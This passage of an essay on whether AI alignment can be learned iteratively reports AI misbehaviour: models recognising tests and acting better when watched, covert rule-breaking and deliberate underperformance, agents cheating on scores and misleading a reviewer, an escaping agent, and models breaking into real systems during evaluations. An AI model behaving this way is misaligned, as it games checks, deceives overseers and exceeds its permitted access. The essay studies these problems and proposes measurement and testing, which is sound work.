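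Wentworth answered that people who measure an easy thing in order to learn about a hard one usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would often do better to ignore the easy measurement. Some fields avoid this mistake, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product, but he believed that fields without such a check mostly fail to progress or only appear to progress.

Ignoring the measurement seems too extreme. Durand's small propellers were a useful guide to large ones, though he could say so only after Lesley had flown the full-size propellers. Wentworth is right that nobody knows how good a substitute is before comparing it with the real thing, and for a critical try that comparison comes too late. But developers can check how well one model served as a guide to the next.

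### Making the steps smaller

A proposal from March 2026 accepts much of the pessimists' case. Every plan for aligning superintelligence, whether theoretical or experimental, uses evidence from a world without superintelligence, so it must eventually extrapolate beyond that evidence. But how far it must extrapolate is not fixed. Wentworth had sorted possible worlds into those where the iterative design loop works and those where it fails, as if people could only find out which kind they were in. The proposal argues that people can make their world more like the first kind, either by increasing the chance that lessons from one system apply to the next or by reducing the difference between the two systems.

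Developers can also run the loop in ways that hide fewer problems. If they keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, some version may eventually pass by luck. If each badly behaved version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and developers try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the permitted error by the number of attempts. If developers make the test strict enough that each bad version has only a 0.25 per cent chance of passing, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to about 5 per cent. Developers can also reserve some tests that they never train against, and abandon the model if it fails one.

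Smaller steps mainly help against sudden gains in capability, and reserved tests mainly help against hidden problems. Neither helps much when developers are looking for the wrong thing or can't measure what they want. Smaller steps also take longer. The 2026 proposal acknowledges that most of its measures would require much less competition between companies and countries, but it doesn't explain how to bring that about.

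### Do the tests still measure behaviour?

Developers can compare one model with the next only if their tests measure the same thing in both. Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the comparison invalid. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during an experimental training run.

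A rise in test awareness can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognised 2 per cent of tests, testers would see misbehaviour in 9.8 per cent of cases. If it recognised 20.6 per cent, they would see misbehaviour in about 7.9 per cent, an apparent improvement of about a fifth, although its behaviour in ordinary use had not changed. If it recognised 90 per cent, they would see misbehaviour in 1 per cent.

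Apollo Research and OpenAI also produced some of the better evidence that alignment methods carry over. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 kinds of test unlike those in its training, covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

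Researchers detect evaluation awareness mainly by reading a model's written reasoning, so they depend on monitorability, which is how well people or other programs can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI reported in 2026 that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra. If it continues to decline, developers will find it harder to tell whether a model did well on a test because it behaves well or because it recognised the test. A decline in one model does not establish a trend, and OpenAI's monitors still caught an escaping agent in September 2026.

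This kind of evidence is more relevant to the dispute than the general improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because it concerns the tools developers use to learn from each system. At least two of those tools have shown signs of working less well as models became more capable.

### What measurement would narrow the dispute

The two sides disagree about how much of an alignment method's effect carries over to a more capable model. Developers could measure this by applying last year's method unchanged to this year's model and recording how many failures it still prevents before they improve the method. They normally adjust their methods for every model, so they can't tell how much of the effect carried over and how much came from the adjustments.

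For example, suppose a method cuts a certain kind of failure from 10 per cent of cases to 1 per cent on the model it was designed for, removing 90 per cent of the failures. On the next model, the unchanged method cuts them from 12 per cent to 3 per cent, removing 75 per cent. On the one after, it cuts them from 15 per cent to 9 per cent, removing only 40 per cent. This decline would support Yudkowsky. If the share removed stayed near 90 per cent over several large increases in capability, that would support Christiano. Developers would also need to report the size of each increase, since a method that keeps working through ten small increases may fail after one large one.

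Developers would have to measure the failure rates in situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests, or correct for recognition as in the calculation above. Real use is the best source, and companies already have records of it, though outsiders mostly don't.

Counting failures in this way would still miss the ones that nobody notices. To estimate how many there are, one team could train a fault into a model, such as a hidden goal or a habit of cheating when it seems unlikely to be caught, and ask another team to find it without being told what it is. If the second team found 15 faults out of 20, its detection rate would be 75 per cent. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether detection was keeping up. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that training produces by accident, so the detection rate for accidental faults is probably lower. But a falling rate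 would still be a clear warning, and developers would get it while they could still correct the models.

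## Must alignment wait until capable systems exist?

If some alignment failures appear only in more capable systems, one could conclude that developers should build those systems first and solve alignment afterwards. The argument starts from the practice view of engineering:

1. Designers learn much of what they need only by working with the device.
2. For alignment, the device that matters is an AI far more capable than any that exists now.
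3. Developers can therefore learn much of what they need only once they have such an AI.
4. So earlier work on alignment is mostly wasted, and people can leave the problem until then.

An optimistic version adds that the capable AI would do the research itself and finish in months what might take people decades. Few people defend the whole argument this bluntly, but AI companies have relied on parts of it.

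### From Newcomen to thermodynamics

The steam engine is the best example of practice coming before theory. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine to pump water out of a coal mine near Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder below a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the air outside pushed the piston down. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rods from the other. Each stroke lifted about 10 gallons of water 153 feet, and the engine made about 12 strokes a minute, or roughly 5.5 horsepower. It turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's heat into useful work, which was acceptable at a mine, where coal was cheap.

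Nobody had a theory of how heat produces work, so engineers improved the steam engine by trial. Around 1770 Smeaton, who had earlier tested water wheels by parameter variation, did the same with a small experimental engine. He roughly doubled the work that Newcomen-type engines got from a bushel of coal.

James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, had meanwhile found a larger improvement. In the winter of 1763 to 1764 he was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, and its boiler ran out of steam after a few strokes. He measured the steam and found that each stroke used several times as much as the cylinder could hold. The jet of cold water that condensed the steam also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it.

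Watt also noticed that the steam from one pound of water could bring about six pounds of cold water to the boil. That ratio is consistent with modern measurements, since a kilogram of steam gives off about 2,260 kilojoules when it condenses, and heating a kilogram of water from 10°C to 100°C takes about 377 kilojoules. The chemist Joseph Black explained to Watt that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it boils without getting any hotter.

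In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. The engines he and Matthew Boulton sold from 1776 used roughly a quarter to a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine. Some writers have credited the invention to Black's theory, but Watt denied that it had given him the idea.

The theory came 112 years after Newcomen's engine. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot imagined an ideal engine that took heat from a hot body, did work, and passed heat to a cold body. It could also run in reverse, using the same amount of work to move the heat back. If some other engine did more work with the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the hot body, and still have work left over. This would be perpetual motion, so Carnot concluded that no engine can do more work than the ideal one with the same heat.

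Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that an engine never uses up, which was wrong. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work and heat convert into each other at a fixed rate. By 1851 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had rebuilt Carnot's result on that basis, and their work founded thermodynamics. The largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is:

1 − T_c / T_h

T_h is the temperature of the hot body and T_c that of the cold one, both in kelvins. With steam at 100°C (373 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K), the limit is 16 per cent. With steam at 180°C (453 K), it is 31 per cent. Engineers in Cornwall already knew from experience that high-pressure steam, which is hotter, saved coal. The formula explained why and showed how much they could hope to save.

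Later engineers could start from Carnot's theory. In the 1890s, Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine as close to Carnot's ideal as he could. His first plan didn't work, but after several years of testing, he had an engine by 1897 that turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's heat into work, far more than the steam engines of the time.

This history supports the first premise, with a qualification. Newcomen's engine relied on air pressure, which natural philosophers had demonstrated in the previous century, though historians disagree about how much of their work he knew.

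The history of steam engines gives much less support to waiting. Steam engineers learned from weak engines instead of waiting for powerful ones, and Watt learned from a model that could barely run. Boilers exploded for most of a century after engineers raised the pressure far beyond what they understood. An AI developer who followed the engineers' early example would study every system on the way to the most capable one.

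### Devices that began as theory

The theory of radio came before any working radio. In 1865 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell published equations implying that electric and magnetic disturbances travel as waves at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced such waves in his laboratory in the late 1880s, and within a decade Guglielmo Marconi was using them to send telegraph messages. Theorists then learned from practice. Many physicists had expected radio waves to travel in straight lines out into space, and so not to reach far around the Earth. Marconi tried anyway, and in 1901 he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic. Physicists later found that an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere reflects the waves back.

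The laser took longer. Albert Einstein described the process behind it in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first one in 1960, using a ruby. Another physicist had measured how efficiently ruby gives off light and got about 1 per cent, which made ruby look hopeless. Maiman measured it again and got about 75 per cent.

The two atomic bombs of 1945 are a closer comparison, because the same laboratory designed both. One fired a piece of uranium into another piece. The physicists trusted their theory and laboratory measurements so much that the United States used this bomb on Hiroshima without ever testing a complete one. The other had to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. They weren't sure this would work, so they tested it in New Mexico first.

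How much designers can learn beforehand therefore depends on the device and on how good the theory is. In each of these cases, as with the turbojet and Chicago Pile-1, physicists had laws from which they could calculate at least roughly what a device would do. Nobody has comparable laws for what a trained network will pursue. Alignment is closer to steam in this respect, so the first premise largely holds for it.

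### What early work can do

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because needing the device to finish the work doesn't make it useless to start earlier.

Researchers were already working on RLHF when language models could hardly write a coherent paragraph. In 2017, Christiano and other researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company couldn't have developed constitutional AI without the earlier work on RLHF. But Anthropic also thought that constitutional AI works only on large models, which would mean that researchers couldn't have shown in 2017 that it worked.

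The argument also assumes that developers will learn enough before a system does serious harm. Suppose they need six years of work to align a capable system, and could do two of them before it exists. If the system could do serious harm after five years, the early work decides whether they finish in time. If it could do so after one year, they are too late either way, and if after twenty, they have enough time either way. Steam engineers had more than a century to learn, and boiler explosions killed only people nearby. Nobody knows which case applies to AI, and this uncertainty is a reason to start early.

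Developers would also need to be able to stop and correct the capable system while studying it, which they can't do once a critical try has failed.

### Anthropic's case for hands-on work

In 2023 Anthropic took a position close to the third step of the argument. It held that rapid progress in science and engineering needs close contact with the object of study. It also thought that many of its most serious worries might arise only with systems near human level, and that progress on them would be difficult or impossible without such systems. This was one of its reasons for building advanced models itself.

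Anthropic did not conclude that alignment could wait. It described three possible worlds. In one, existing methods such as RLHF are already nearly enough. In another, alignment takes a large scientific and engineering effort. In the third, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic warned that the third world might look like the first until very powerful systems exist. People who wait for signs of trouble might therefore see none until it was too late.

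Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly thinks that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compares using them to study alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

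Amodei's own work weakens the comparison. In 2016 he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described how a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess up or switch off its own cameras. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents were trying to fool the program that scored them. The researchers had identified reward hacking without any capable system to study. But their paper didn't give later developers a reliable way to prevent it, which partly supports Amodei's view.

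Amodei now wants companies to slow down because he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful operations, alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside models. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He gives no calculation for either guess, but if both are right, companies that continue at their present speed won't learn enough in time.

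In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people. He also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it can't. The objection is strong, given that Anthropic itself has warned of a world that looks safe until the end.

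### Barak's case against waiting

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, also gives priority to learning from experience. He expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within two to four years. He thought it would largely be a scaled-up version of present models, so lessons from them would still apply. He doubted any safety method that showed no sign of working on existing models.

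Nevertheless, he argued that safety won't take care of itself. Airlines, passengers and regulators have always had strong reasons to want safe flights, and only about one in 16 million commercial flights now has a fatal accident. But deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall a hundredfold, halving about every seven and a half years. The same fall in four years would require a halving about every seven months. Aviation engineers also had a fairly clear measure of success, whereas a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

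Barak also rejected the plan of building an expert AI researcher, having it solve alignment, and only then releasing powerful AI. He gave two reasons:

- He expected no gap in which to carry out the plan. Abilities improve unevenly, and many companies release them as they appear, so by the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, people will already be using similar systems for dangerous work.
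- He expected no single brilliant idea to solve the problem. As in computer security, people will need many layers of protection, and some take years to put in place. Finding a software flaw quickly helps little if nobody has built a secure way to send out the repair. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

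Events since then support the first reason. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, while Anthropic was also selling Claude to the public. The second reason is plausible, but the comparison with computer security doesn't prove it. If the main difficulty is what a model pursues, better training might remove much of that difficulty at once. Much of Barak's optimism also depends on his assumption that future systems will resemble present ones, which Yudkowsky and Christiano dispute.

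Barak did want AI to help with safety research. He proposed that developers always devote a fixed, sufficiently large share of their computing to safety, instead of planning to use AI first for safety and later for everything else.

### What automated researchers have done

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents this as a question about how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The researchers measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.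 However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a broader test from an Anthropic fellowship programme. They chose ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and power seeking. Four agents surveyed the existing research on each failure, and then five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on it for up to 48 hours. Each copy repeatedly did the following:

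1. It proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it, before seeing any results.
2. It submitted the code to a monitor, another AI model, which rejected methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data.
3. It trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. It received a score from a separate program and shared the result with the other copies.

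The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark (a standard set of test questions):

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed 60 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so that a method couldn't win by doing well on only one. For example, closing 60 per cent on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another gives √(0.6 × 0.1), or about 24 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 35 per cent.

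For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held when another AI invented new situations to provoke the failure. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, however, the improvement didn't generalise.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

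The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours a method that scored well by chance. The comparison mainly shows that trying many methods and checking each one works better than proposing a method without trying it.

The researchers also checked whether the methods had made the models less capable, but their check could miss a drop of about 10 to 12 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and by about that much under five of them.

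The experiment most relevant to the argument for waiting is a smaller one, in which a weaker model tried to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72 per cent. But the stronger model was only two points ahead on a capability index, 158 against 156, and had already had some alignment training, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI could align one far more capable than itself.

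These experiments count against the idea that early work is wasted, because the agents depended on it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When the researchers removed the survey of earlier work, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though they ran that comparison only once. The agents also needed the benchmarks, which people had built, to measure their improvement.

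The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they report came from those attempts. In most of the 39, the agent reran the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The cheating did little damage because the researchers used a benchmark to determine which methods worked. When research can't be scored automatically, people would have to judge the AI's work, and more determined cheating could do more harm.

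### Experience that nobody can hurry

AI researchers can compress only some of the work. If a share p of a project's time speeds up by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. Suppose a research programme would take 25 years, and AI makes 80 per cent of it a hundred times faster. The whole programme then goes about 4.8 times faster and takes just over five years. Making that 80 per cent infinitely fast would save only another two or three months.

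Once Claude was writing most of the code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck. The company also points out that, however intelligent the researcher, the only way to learn what a drug does over decades of use is to wait.

Engineers can sometimes reproduce years of wear in a short test, as the Comet investigators did by repeatedly pressurizing a cabin in a water tank. But the investigators had to suspect fatigue first, because engineers can't tell which part of ordinary use to speed up if they don't know what might cause the failure.

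Some failures take a long time to develop. The August experiments went quickly because each attempt needed only half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. If each of 150 attempts needed a three-day trial, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days. More agents could run more trials at once, but they couldn't learn from trials that hadn't finished.

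To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks, developers need to observe about three million tasks without a failure. If each task takes three days, 10,000 agents working in parallel would need about two and a half years. The tasks would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the agents behaved as they would outside the test.

Sometimes a failure has to happen in operation before anyone knows to test for it. After Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going outside its permitted targets. An automated researcher could now try hundreds of ways to improve on that test, but it could not have done so before the break-ins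 because the test didn't exist.
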